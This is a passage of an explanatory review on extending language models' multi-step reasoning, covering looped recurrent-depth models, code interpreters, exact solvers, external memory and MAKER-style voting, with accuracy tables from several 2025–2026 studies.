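In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) converted Qwen2.5-0.5B into a model of this kind. Its first six and last six layers run once, and the twelve in the middle repeat. The model is given a scrambled list of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max", "Max passes to Eve" and "Eve passes to Kai", and has to name who comes three steps after Ben. For most of training, Shapiro graded the internal state after every pass, to train it to represent Max after one pass, Eve after two and Kai after three. For the last 1,000 training steps, Shapiro graded only the final answer.

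The model kept working one step at a time. On new problems, its state held the correct intermediate name in 97.7% of cases. When Shapiro made it continue past the answer, it moved on to the next correct name 93% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule once per pass, so it overshoots the answer unless something stops it there.

Reliable depth grew in proportion to training depth:

| Deepest problem in training | Depth at which accuracy fell below 71% | Ratio |
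|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.75 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 9.01 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 11.61 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 17.93 | 1.49 |

Shapiro chose the 71% threshold because each step is effectively a choice among four options. At 71% per step, four steps in a row succeed about 25% of the time, the same rate as one random guess. Thresholds of 60% and 80% gave similarly steady ratios. So did a version that left the original weights unchanged and trained only 6 million added ones. It reached depth 11.56 after training to depth 8.

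Beyond that point, accuracy falls faster than a small, constant error rate per step would explain. The model trained to depth 12 scored 86% at depth 16, 70% at depth 18, 46% at depth 20 and 11% at depth 22. If a chain that goes wrong never recovers, these scores imply that each step succeeded about 90% of the time between depths 16 and 18, but only about 49% of the time between depths 20 and 22. By that measure, the model is still brittle, although it fails at a greater depth.

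The looped model still solved deeper problems than a model that wrote out its steps. Shapiro fine-tuned the same base model to write each step as text, and this version solved 127 of 128 problems at depth 10, 13 at depth 11 and none at depths 12 to 14. The looped model, trained to depth 8, solved 53% of problems at depths 11 to 14. The two models had different training histories, so looping may not account for the whole difference.

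Shapiro trained the looped model to follow the rule backwards. It could learn to do this, but no version met the required standard on the new skill while keeping its old skills.

### What keeps a loop accurate?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, reached a ratio of at least 16 with the same base model, so 1.5 is not a general limit on looping. In their task, the model tracks five objects in five boxes. As in Shapiro's training, the state after each pass has to match the situation after the same number of moves. They also rescale the numbers in that state after every pass to keep their overall size constant. Otherwise, slight growth or shrinkage on each pass could add up to a large change over hundreds of passes.

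After training on at most 32 moves, the model averaged 95.5% accuracy over six random seeds at giving the complete arrangement after 512 moves. The reported spread implies that five runs were almost perfect and one scored about 73%. When the same base model wrote out every arrangement, it scored 100% at 32 moves, 36% at 64 and under 1% at 256.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time, using an easier version of the task that asks about a single box. They trained these models on up to 16 moves. With both ingredients, all three runs scored at least 99% at 256 moves. Without rescaling, accuracy fell below 60% at about 29 moves. With rescaling but with the final answer as the target for every pass, accuracy fell below 60% at about 32 to 34 moves. With rescaling but only the last pass graded, one run lasted to 128 moves and two failed much earlier.

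Correct intermediate states are seldom available for training outside artificial tasks. The team therefore used the model's own answers as targets. The first ten moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the model's answer to that shorter problem can serve as the target for pass ten. A model trained this way, with only final answers supplied, scored 85% at 256 moves.

A looped model must also stop at the right time, because the tested model's answers got worse within a few passes after it finished. The researchers trained it to signal when it had finished, and at 512 moves it scored 92.9%, compared with 93.2% when they supplied the right number of passes.

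The method was less reliable on larger models. With 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, the best of three runs at each size was perfect at 256 moves, but the averages were 72%, 58% and 81%. The method also barely helped models decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another. No version got past 3.5 times its training depth on this task. A solver can explore such a network in many directions at once, so there is no single correct state for each pass to match.

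Looping alone achieves much less. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained small looped models from scratch on 2 to 10 swaps among five objects, ran one pass per swap and graded only the final arrangement. The best model got 99.4% of arrangements completely right at 11 to 19 swaps, 35.1% at 20 to 40 and 0.2% at 40 to 80. Looping did help, since an ordinary transformer with 12 separate layers scored 38.1% at 11 to 19 swaps and zero at 20 to 40.

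The format of the input mattered as much as the architecture. Models did best when each swap was a single token and they were given no position codes. In this format, a model with one shared layer scored 90.6% at 11 to 19 swaps. Adding standard position codes cut the score to 18.0%, and then also spelling out each swap in several tokens cut it to 0.3%, although both versions were perfect at the training lengths. The single-token format is convenient for experiments, but ordinary text does not represent each step as one token.

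Running more passes than there were swaps helped a little. At 20 to 40 swaps, one model's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 29.4% with 25% more passes, but was only 24.4% with three times as many passes as swaps. At 40 to 80 swaps, Jung and colleagues found no number of passes that meaningfully improved accuracy.

### Why loops eventually fail

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the internal states of small looped models that follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. They trained the models on chains of up to 11 steps and graded only the final answer. In one design, a fixed position in the text holds the current entity, and each pass replaces it with the next.

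When the input was 30 tokens long, this model got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the team put the stored state from the same chain cut to 20 tokens into the longer run, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%, even though the relations were the same. The longer input had evidently damaged the state that each step starts from.

In a second design, which passes the current entity along the list of relations, the model could hold the right entity in a form that the next step could not use. After several extra passes, Liang, Jin and Pan could still read the correct entity from the state in 96.9% of cases, but a measure of how well the next step worked had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed set of numbers to the state raised it to 0.70. Because they changed the states and observed the effect, this is much stronger evidence about the cause than a correlation between attention and accuracy.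 The result is also consistent with the benefit of rescaling, though nobody has shown that both remedies correct the same fault.

They also found that a looped model can extrapolate without carrying out every step. One task is to repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. If a multiplier is 25, the result is 26 for any odd number and 1 for any even number, so it depends only on whether the previous number was odd. On tasks like this, models often answered longer problems correctly while their states showed little trace of the earlier numbers. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because different arrangements always lead to different results. Success at 512 swaps is therefore better evidence of exact state tracking than success at 512 of these multiplications.

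### A longer horizon is not an unlimited one

The ratios of reached depth to trained depth are hard to compare because the studies use different thresholds:

| Model and task | Trained depth | Reached depth | Meaning of "reached" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleLogic, richest logic | 14 | about 42 | Accuracy falls to chance | about 3 |
| Shapiro, looped, chain of names | 12 | 17.9 | Accuracy falls below 71% | 1.5 |
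| Jung and colleagues, looped, swaps | 10 | 19 | 99.4% average at depths 11–19 | 1.9 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, written steps, one box | 16 | 20 | Accuracy falls below 60% | 1.2 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, looped without rescaling, one box | 16 | 29 | Accuracy falls below 60% | 1.8 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, full method, all five boxes | 32 | at least 512 | 95.5% at the deepest test | at least 16 |

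The ScaleLogic ratio marks the point of complete failure, so it isn't twice as good as Shapiro's even though the number is twice as large. Accuracy had already fallen to 40% at twice the trained depth, so a 71% threshold would give a ratio below 2.

The last row has no upper end because the test stopped at 512 moves. If the weakest of the six runs kept a constant error rate, its 73% at 512 moves would imply a 50% horizon of about 1,130 moves. But a looped model's error rate may not stay constant. Some runs trained without intermediate labels answered questions about individual boxes accurately at 256 moves but only at chance level at 512, so a test that ended at 256 would have missed the failure. Further training with stretched position numbers repaired these runs, and the best reached 99.7% at 512 moves.

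## How much does running code change the results?

On the hidden-formula test, running code removes most or all of the collapse in the strongest models. Koplow and colleagues gave Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 the code tools that OpenAI and Anthropic supply with them, and drew the problems from the same pool as in the unaided runs. These are the correct answers with tools:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 |
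|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without tools, neither model scored above 3% at the two larger depths. Four of Sol's 50 requests at depth 255 ended in server errors, even after retries. Excluding them gives 44 of 46 correct, or 96%, which is the better estimate of what the model can do. Counting them as failures gives 44 of 50, or 88%, which is closer to what a user would have received.

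With 50 trials, these scores cannot rule out a slow decline. The 95% Jeffreys interval is about 95% to 100% for 50 out of 50, and about 87% to 99% for 44 out of 46. Small error rates also compound over a whole formula. A model that found each term with 98% probability and never corrected a mistake would rebuild a 255-term formula only about 0.6% of the time. If a checker flagged each wrong term so that the model could retry it, the model would find all 255 terms in about 260 attempts on average. Unlike an unaided model, one that can run code could write such a checker itself.

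### Smaller models with a sandbox

Koplow and colleagues built the tool themselves for the four Qwen models. It extracted any code from the model's response, ran it in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted permissions) and added the result or error message to the conversation. The model could then revise its program, for up to ten rounds.

The two Thinking models stayed accurate with tools, whereas without them they had fallen close to chance by depth 31. The larger model was nearly perfect at the greater depths. At depth 127 it often needed to run code only once, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its code.

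The two Instruct models also improved, but their accuracy still declined with depth. With tools, effective prefix lengths grew almost as fast as depth, and the lowest slope was 0.96. At that slope, a model behaves as if it misses about one more term at depth 31 than at depth 0, which can be enough to lower its accuracy.

Copying errors may be part of the problem, because a program needs the known terms and the rows as data, and the model probably has to type them in. At depth 255, the rows alone contain at least 8,576 digits. The interpreter calculates reliably, but it cannot correct a digit the model copied wrongly.

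### When researchers supply the solver

For the swap puzzles, Guo and colleagues gave their models an exact solver rather than having them write a program. The models passed the starting order and the target order to the solver, which returned a list of swaps. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored 76 to 94% with the solver, compared with 17 to 42% unaided.

GPT-4o's unaided accuracy fell from 87.5% on the shallowest puzzles to 6.6% on the deepest. With the solver, it fell much less:

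| Depth | Accuracy with solver | Gain over unaided, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 94.2% | 6.7 |
| 11–20 | 93.8% | 29.3 |
| 21–30 | 92.1% | 49.1 |
| 31–40 | 89.4% | 63.6 |
| 41–50 | 86.7% | 72.8 |
| Over 50 | 82.3% | 75.7 |

The solver is exact, so Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in formatting, parsing and copying. These mistakes can increase with depth because deeper puzzles have longer solutions. The deepest puzzles also have more items, so the orders to be copied are longer. An extra error rate of about 0.3% per swap would be enough to explain the decline from 94% to 82%.

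A supplied solver gives a model more help than an interpreter, because the model only has to enter two lists correctly and report the answer. With an interpreter, it has to recognise the kind of problem, choose a method, write the program and notice if the result is wrong.

In these puzzles, an obvious program would try every sequence of swaps, shortest first, but 16 items have about 21 trillion possible orders, so this could take far too long. A better program would repeatedly swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, which takes a few lines of code and always finds a solution. A model writing its own program might choose either method, but a model given the solver doesn't have to choose.

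Guo and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on the benefit of handing work to a tool. They also report 84 to 95% accuracy with a solver and 21 to 44% unaided on tasks adapted from software repairs, web navigation and database queries. These gains are a poor guide to everyday work of this kind, which rarely comes with an exact solver.

### The Apple puzzles with an interpreter

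Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave the four Apple puzzles to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 with and without thinking. They compared direct answers with three kinds of help:

- **Interpreter:** the model writes a program in the language Python, and a computer runs it.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a program and works out by itself what the program would do.
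- **Scratchpad:** the model gives its answer in up to five parts and saves notes between them. It sees the notes again at each stage, but not its earlier responses.

Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes, from 3 to 13. These are DeepSeek-R1's successes out of 30:

| Puzzle | Direct | Simulated code | Scratchpad | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 15 | 12 | 13 | 30 |
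| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| River Crossing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Blocks World | 9 | 15 | 21 | 30 |

With the interpreter, all four models solved the Tower of Hanoi every time at every size. None solved it with nine or more disks in any other condition. Their failure with the scratchpad is more evidence that lack of space does not explain the collapse, since the moves for nine disks would have fitted even in a single response.

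Results on Blocks World depended more on the model. With the interpreter, both reasoning models solved all 30 puzzles, but Qwen 3 without thinking solved 12 and DeepSeek-V3 solved 6. The scratchpad helped DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles with up to 11 blocks but not with 13, and it made Qwen 3 Thinking slightly worse.

With an interpreter, each model's score on a given puzzle is the same at all six sizes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved River Crossing four times out of five at every size. If it had written a new program each time, with an 80% chance of success, this would happen only about once in 200 experiments. The most likely explanation is that each attempt produced one general program, which then ran at all six sizes. A model's 30 results on a puzzle would then come from only five programs. Size would not affect whether a program was correct, though it could still affect how long the program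 took to run.

The River Crossing scores are harder to trust. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, but puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with the original three-person boat. Sixteen of DeepSeek-R1's 24 successes were on puzzles with seven or more pairs, so either those puzzles used a larger boat or the scoring accepted invalid solutions. The other eight successes, on puzzles with three and five pairs, are unaffected.

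No model solved Checker Jumping with any of the tools. The smallest version has three checkers of each colour and needs 15 moves. Its seven-position board allows 140 arrangements, so a correct search program would finish almost instantly. The failure must therefore come from the programs or from how the models reported their results. Song and colleagues conclude that models still cannot solve some hard problems even with tools, but they leave the analysis of such failures to future work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

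Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools because, they argue, programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could succeed by recalling one. These results partly support that argument, since with an interpreter the models solved the familiar Tower of Hanoi but not the less familiar Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues think tools become informative when the model has to work out an unknown program. The hidden-formula test comes closer to meeting that condition because a model is less likely to have seen a program for it, although each operation in the program is simple.

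### A tool that only moves the disks

A tool does not help if it leaves the difficult part to the model. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time in the Tower of Hanoi. It blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. The models also had a record of all their earlier moves, so they did not have to track the state themselves, but they still had to choose every move.

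When the models chose moves one at a time, accuracy collapsed with fewer disks than when they listed the whole solution. They often returned to earlier positions and then repeated the moves they had made from there. Su and colleagues suggest that a model listing the whole solution can draw on memorised sequences, which help less when it must choose each move separately. They ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results differ greatly from those of Song and colleagues, in which every model solved 13 disks with a program that chose all the moves as well as tracking the disks.

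### Writing code versus running it

A model that uses an interpreter does two things differently from one that reasons in words. It expresses its solution as code, and a computer carries out that code. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by comparing three conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words and may not write code | 17.21% |
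| The model writes a program and simulates it in words | 17.37% |
| A computer runs that same program | 48.84% |

The test used 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, searching networks and planning routes. Six models attempted each problem three times. Writing code without running it changed accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the code added 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71.

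The last two conditions use the same program, but in one a computer runs it and in the other the model simulates it. In 33.08% of cases, the program was right but the model simulated it wrongly, so only the computer got the right answer. In 1.61%, the program was wrong but the model's simulation still reached the right answer. The gain from running the program is the difference, 31.47 points.

Even when a model had written a correct program, it got the wrong answer about 68% of the time when it simulated the program itself. When the program was wrong, simulation gave the right answer only about 3% of the time. This is strong evidence that these models could often specify a calculation they could not carry out. The gap also widened as problems got larger.

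The effect of running code varied widely between tasks. On six tasks that are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, accuracy rose from 16.8% with simulated code to 69.7% with running code. Some of this gain may come from ready-made methods in the scientific libraries that the programs could use, including one for optimisation problems. A program that calls such a library resembles the solver that Guo and colleagues supplied, except that the model still has to state the problem correctly.

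On ten other tasks, including some sorting tasks, every model scored zero in all three conditions. Sorting programs are easy to write, so these zeros may reflect how the tasks presented their data or scored the answers. These ten tasks, a quarter of the total, could not show any difference between the conditions.

When running code failed, the cause was usually the program itself. About 70% of the failed programs ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. Another 9% contained invalid code, 12% crashed and 9% took too long.

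Tong, Feng and colleagues also tested whether code leaves out useful parts of an explanation written in words. They translated programs into words, gave models the translations as reasoning, and measured how often the models then answered correctly. In the main test with Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with translated code and 56.5% with reasoning first written in words. The difference between the last two was not significant, but translated code scored lower in every variation they tried with this model, so code may have lost a little information.

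The six main models were not among the strongest available. In a smaller test on 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with running code, so running code still helped, but by less than it did for the main six. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these figures are hard to compare because they count only 330, 158 and 138 answers respectively. If missing answers counted as failures, its highest score would be in words.

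### The cost in tokens

Running code can replace a lot of written calculation, so it doesn't have to use more tokens. Koplow and colleagues measured token use at depth 31, averaged over 500 runs. Tools increased token use by at most about 35%, in models with 4 billion weights that ran code several times. Models with 30 billion weights often used fewer tokens with tools than without. The sandbox took less than a second, so most of the waiting time came from the model.

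Each new round includes everything written so far, so these counts include the same text more than once, but providers usually charge less for this repeated text. Tools also compare better on cost per correct answer than on cost per attempt, because unaided accuracy at this depth was close to chance.

A supplied solver saves more tokens and time because the model doesn't have to write a program. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o averaged 1,847 tokens and 12.3 seconds per puzzle unaided, but 312 tokens and 3.1 seconds with the solver. Claude Opus 4.5's token use fell from 2,134 to 341.

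Song and colleagues likewise found that tools did not necessarily make Qwen 3 Thinking use more tokens. The scratchpad and simulated code often reduced token use on Checker Jumping and Blocks World. However, every attempt at Checker Jumping failed, so using fewer tokens there was not a gain in efficiency.

### Gains at shallow and deep settings

The gains below are in percentage points over the same model without tools, except in the last row, which compares running code with simulating it.

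| Test and model | Tool | Who wrote the program | Range | Shallow gain | Deep gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden formula, Sol 5.6 | Code interpreter | Model | 15–255 known terms | 0 | 95, or 87 counting server errors |
| Hidden formula, Opus 4.8 | Code interpreter | Model | 15–255 known terms | 40 | 98 |
| Swap puzzles, GPT-4o | Exact solver | Researchers | 1–60 swaps | 7 | 76 |
| Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | Python interpreter | Model | 7–8,191 moves | 0 | 100 |
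| Checker Jumping, DeepSeek-R1 | Python interpreter | Model | 15–195 moves | 0 | 0 |
| 40 algorithmic tasks, six models | Python with libraries | Model | Varies by task | 31 on average across all sizes | Larger than at small sizes |

A tool can bring no gain because the model was already perfect without it, as with Sol at depth 15 and DeepSeek-R1 with three disks, or because the model failed even with it, as DeepSeek-R1 did at Checker Jumping. The gains also don't show which tool is better, because a tool can help only with what the model can't already do. GPT-4o gained less than Opus on the deepest problems even though it had an exact solver, but it is a much older model and its task was different. Measuring how much more a supplied solver helps than an interpreter would require testing the same model with each tool on the same puzzles.

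## What does a tool contribute, and where does its benefit stop?

Giving a model an interpreter could improve its accuracy in four ways. The interpreter carries out each operation exactly, and it stores intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to track in its own text. It also returns output and error messages, which the model can use to correct its program. Finally, writing code may lead the model to a better method, even if the code is never run.

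### Taking the interpreter away

To test that last possibility, Koplow and colleagues took the code interpreter away from the two Qwen Thinking models after they had used it to find a hidden term at depth 31. The researchers told the models that they could no longer run code and gave them new rows for the next term, at depth 32. The successful program and its output stayed in the conversation, and the models could revise their first answer up to three times.

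Across 500 trials, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.2% on the first answer to 0% after revision, while the larger model's stayed at 0.4%. Guessing would score about 0.45%. A correct program therefore gave these models no measurable help unless a computer ran it. Similarly, Tong, Feng and colleagues found that simulating a program was no more accurate than reasoning in words. The test could have missed a small benefit, because both models were close to chance at this depth without tools. A benefit would be easier to detect at depth 3 or 7, where unaided models sometimes succeed.

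Revision did not help either, but the models had no new results to work from. A second experiment, at depth 127, varied how many times a model could run code. One run was often enough for the larger model, but Galanti notes that the smaller one still failed when it could not revise its first program. Feedback therefore matters most for a model whose first program is often wrong. Besides crashes, the output of a program that tests all 220 possible terms can show that none fits the data, which is a sign of a copying mistake.

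Neither experiment separates exact execution from outside memory, because an interpreter provides both.

### Memory outside the model

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies state space models, for which memory is the main obstacle. These models read text one token at a time and keep a summary of it in a memory of fixed size. They therefore need less computation to process long texts than transformers, which can look back at everything they have read.

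They prove that a model with fixed memory must eventually fail at any task whose number of likely answers keeps growing. When the model starts its answer, its memory holds all the information it has about the problem, so it can't reliably give more different answers than its memory has states. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits, which allows about 10^301 states. Two random 310-digit numbers have more than 10^310 possible sums, so the model could add them correctly at most about once in a billion attempts.

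A chain of thought does not remove this limit, because the model can use its earlier text only through the same memory. A single call to a perfect calculator does not either, because the result must fit in that memory before the model can copy it into the answer.

Interactive tool use removes the limit because the model can return to the tool while it writes. In the addition experiments, the tool gave the model two pointers to move along the text one token at a time. The model read one digit from each number, added them to the carry, wrote the result and moved both pointers left. Two digits and a carry can combine in only 200 ways (10 × 10 × 2), so a model that has learned them all from five-digit sums needs no new arithmetic for thousand-digit ones.

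Malach and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can extend this approach to any problem a computer can solve, provided its training examples show the right tool calls. Their learner looks up each case in a table, so the proof doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will work.

With tools, the state space model Mamba could often handle problems longer than those it was trained on. After training on numbers of up to five digits, it added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. For other tasks, the table gives the greatest length at which Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, still had some success, and their accuracy at that length. Both models had the same tools and training examples, and the figures come from the best of several runs.

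| Task | Longest in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 20 digits, 79% |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 14 digits, 12% |
| Evaluating linked logical formulas | 10 formulas | 1,000 formulas, 98% | 1,000 formulas, 5% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 disks, 49% | 8 disks, 100% |

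The 49% success rate on the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi is better than it looks, because a solution takes more than 385,000 tokens and every one must be right. If errors are equally likely at every token, that rate means about one error in 540,000 tokens. But results varied widely between runs, and 49% was the best of ten.

How a model could use a tool mattered as much as having one. Mamba models that could call a calculator only once were perfect on five-digit sums but barely generalised to longer ones. Mamba did poorly even on five-digit sums when it had to predict the memory tool's output instead of receiving it.

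The memory limit alone does not explain these failures, because a 1,000-digit sum contains about 3,300 bits and Mamba's memory consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers. The models probably failed because of what they had learned, long before they ran out of memory. Pythia's results also show that a model with outside memory must still learn to use it at new lengths. The training examples spelled out every tool call, so the experiments show that models can learn to carry out a procedure this way, but not whether they can discover one.

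### A million moves without an interpreter

Models can also complete very long tasks without handing the calculation to an interpreter. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning mode.

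Each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the new position, and an ordinary program passes both to the next call.

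Because no call includes the earlier history, the millionth move is much like the first. When Meyerson and colleagues tested models on samples of single moves, error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 also made one move at a time, but they kept their whole history in context and failed with far fewer disks.

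Even with a stable error rate, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. MAKER therefore samples each move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by three votes.

Suppose each response is right with probability 0.99 and all wrong responses agree, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (0.99/0.01)³ = 99³ = 970,299 times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so voting picks the wrong move only about once in 970,000 steps.

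More generally, if a response is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Applied to the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of one response | Lead required | Errors after voting | Chance that all moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
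| 99% | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 1 in 43 million | 97.6% |

Voting needs few responses when each one is likely to be correct. At 99% accuracy, it takes about 3.1 votes on average for one answer to get three votes ahead. Voting becomes impractical when each response covers too many steps. If the model wrote 1,000 moves at a time, with 99% accuracy on each move, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely correct.

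The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but some were not. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk. Voting usually can't correct a mistake that most responses share. If only 40% of responses were right and the rest all gave the same wrong answer, the right answer would win 23% of the time when the required lead was three votes and 1.7% of the time when it was ten.

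MAKER reduces shared mistakes by discarding responses that are very long or in the wrong format. Accuracy fell to around 90% in responses longer than about 700 tokens, and in one of them the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

The researchers supplied the strategy and broke the task into single moves, so the model didn't have to plan. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini itself split multiplications into simpler parts and voted on the split, the partial answers and how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, although multiplication is unusually easy to break into parts.

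### What does a correct program show about the model?

Researchers disagree about how much credit a model deserves when it succeeds with a tool. Lawsen's reply to the Apple paper treated a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that the model has learned the method. In one example from *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a model works out a possible answer from a simple case and then uses code to explore other cases. The paper goes further than Lawsen and describes such models as "*thinking with* tools".

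In *On Illusion of Thinking*, msukhareva argues that calling a tool does not show reasoning. Like Shojaee and colleagues, msukhareva suspects that models recall the program for the Tower of Hanoi, and describes this as "almost certainly memorisation". An experimenter could test this by changing a rule so that the standard program fails, for example by banning moves between two of the pegs.

Memorisation explains less on the hidden-formula test, where the model still has to recognise which familiar operations the problem needs and combine them correctly.

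The interpreter does account for much of the stability. It makes no more mistakes per operation with 255 terms than with 15. The model determines whether the program is right and whether it receives the right data. The two readings therefore support different claims:

| Claim | Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can write a program that finds the next term at depth 255 | The model | Strong: Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 succeeded in at least 95% of completed trials |
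| It can do the same calculation in text | The model | Against: 1% or less at depth 255 |
| It worked out the method instead of recalling a similar one | The model | Unsettled |
| It finds the next term reliably at large depths | The model with an interpreter | Strong, up to depth 255 |
| It would be as reliable on tasks with no known method | The model with an interpreter | None from this test |

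The results with tools are the relevant ones for someone choosing a system that will always have tools, but they would mislead someone who expects the model to check a long calculation just by reading it.

Results for a model alone can even give the wrong ranking, because which model is better can depend on how the system uses it. Malach and colleagues trained a Mamba model and a Pythia transformer, each with 1.4 billion weights, to fix a bug in collections of up to 16 short program files. Pythia did better on small collections, at least when both models learned from another coding agent's work. On collections larger than those in training, Mamba kept more of its accuracy than Pythia when both had learned to run the code, change a few files and run it again. Mamba lost this advantage when both had learned to read everything once and then write all the changes.

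### Where tools stop helping

An interpreter runs a program exactly as written, even if its logic is wrong. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that code that ran but contained faulty logic could reduce accuracy. Code that failed to run sometimes helped, because the error made the model reconsider. Geometry problems gained the least of the four types the paper compared.

Handing the calculation to a tool can also weaken the rest of a model's argument. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models' mathematical solutions with and without an interpreter, using GPT-5 to classify the mistakes. With the interpreter, models made fewer errors in arithmetic and algebra but more errors of logic and more unjustified assumptions, and fewer of their solutions were free of errors. GPT-5's classifications may be imperfect, but the result suggests that a correct calculation does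 not show that the reasoning around it is sound.

Giving a model the correct result of a calculation does not always repair its reasoning. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested models on predicting what a program would output. When a model made a calculation error, a tool supplied the right value and the model was asked to continue from there. This corrected 58% of the failures caused by calculation errors.

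A model can still make mistakes when it passes data to a tool, and Guo and colleagues found that smaller models made more of them. Even with only one copying error per 100,000 digits, a model that typed the rows of the hidden-formula test into its program would make at least one mistake in 0.9% of problems at depth 15 and 8% at depth 255. A program that reads the data directly from a file would avoid these copying errors.

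A model may also use its tools badly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen3 model that used Python to confirm its own reasoning instead of to solve the problem. A model that works this way still has to do the long calculation in text first. In one example from the paper, the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, which had little training with Python, took an inefficient path to a wrong answer when it had the tool. *ToolLibGen* (2025) found that writing programs did not always work better than reasoning in words. Tools helped when they contained a useful method for the problem, but irrelevant ones could interfere.

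The largest gains in these experiments came on tasks with a known procedure and an exact answer. Guo and colleagues limit their claims to such tasks and exclude summaries, conversation and creative writing, where many answers are acceptable. They also leave error-prone tools to future work. Galanti cautions that the hidden-formula test does not show how often the same collapse occurs in less orderly tasks.

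Finally, writing the program can itself be a deep task. This problem doesn't arise in the hidden-formula test, because the same few loops work for 15 terms or 255. It would arise with a contract that has 200 amendments, each written in ordinary language and many referring to earlier ones. A program could apply the amendments in order without error, but the model would first have to translate every one into code correctly. At 99.5% accuracy per amendment, it would get all 200 right only 37% of the time.

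Software repair shows a similar decline. To create training examples for the bug-fixing task, Malach and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that could read, edit and run the files. Its success rate fell as the number of files grew from 4 to 16, even though they told it what the bug was and how to fix it. The interpreter could show that the program still failed, but the agent had to find every place that needed a change.

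### A long proof with an outside check

In mathematics, it is possible to check exactly the reasoning that no existing program could have done for the model. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how long waves can stay sharply focused. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day.

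OpenAI's proof is much better evidence against simple memorisation than a program for the Tower of Hanoi, because there was no published proof to recall. Lean confirmed the argument but did not supply the equation. The dates also don't suggest that Lean guided the search, since OpenAI had the proof before the Lean version.

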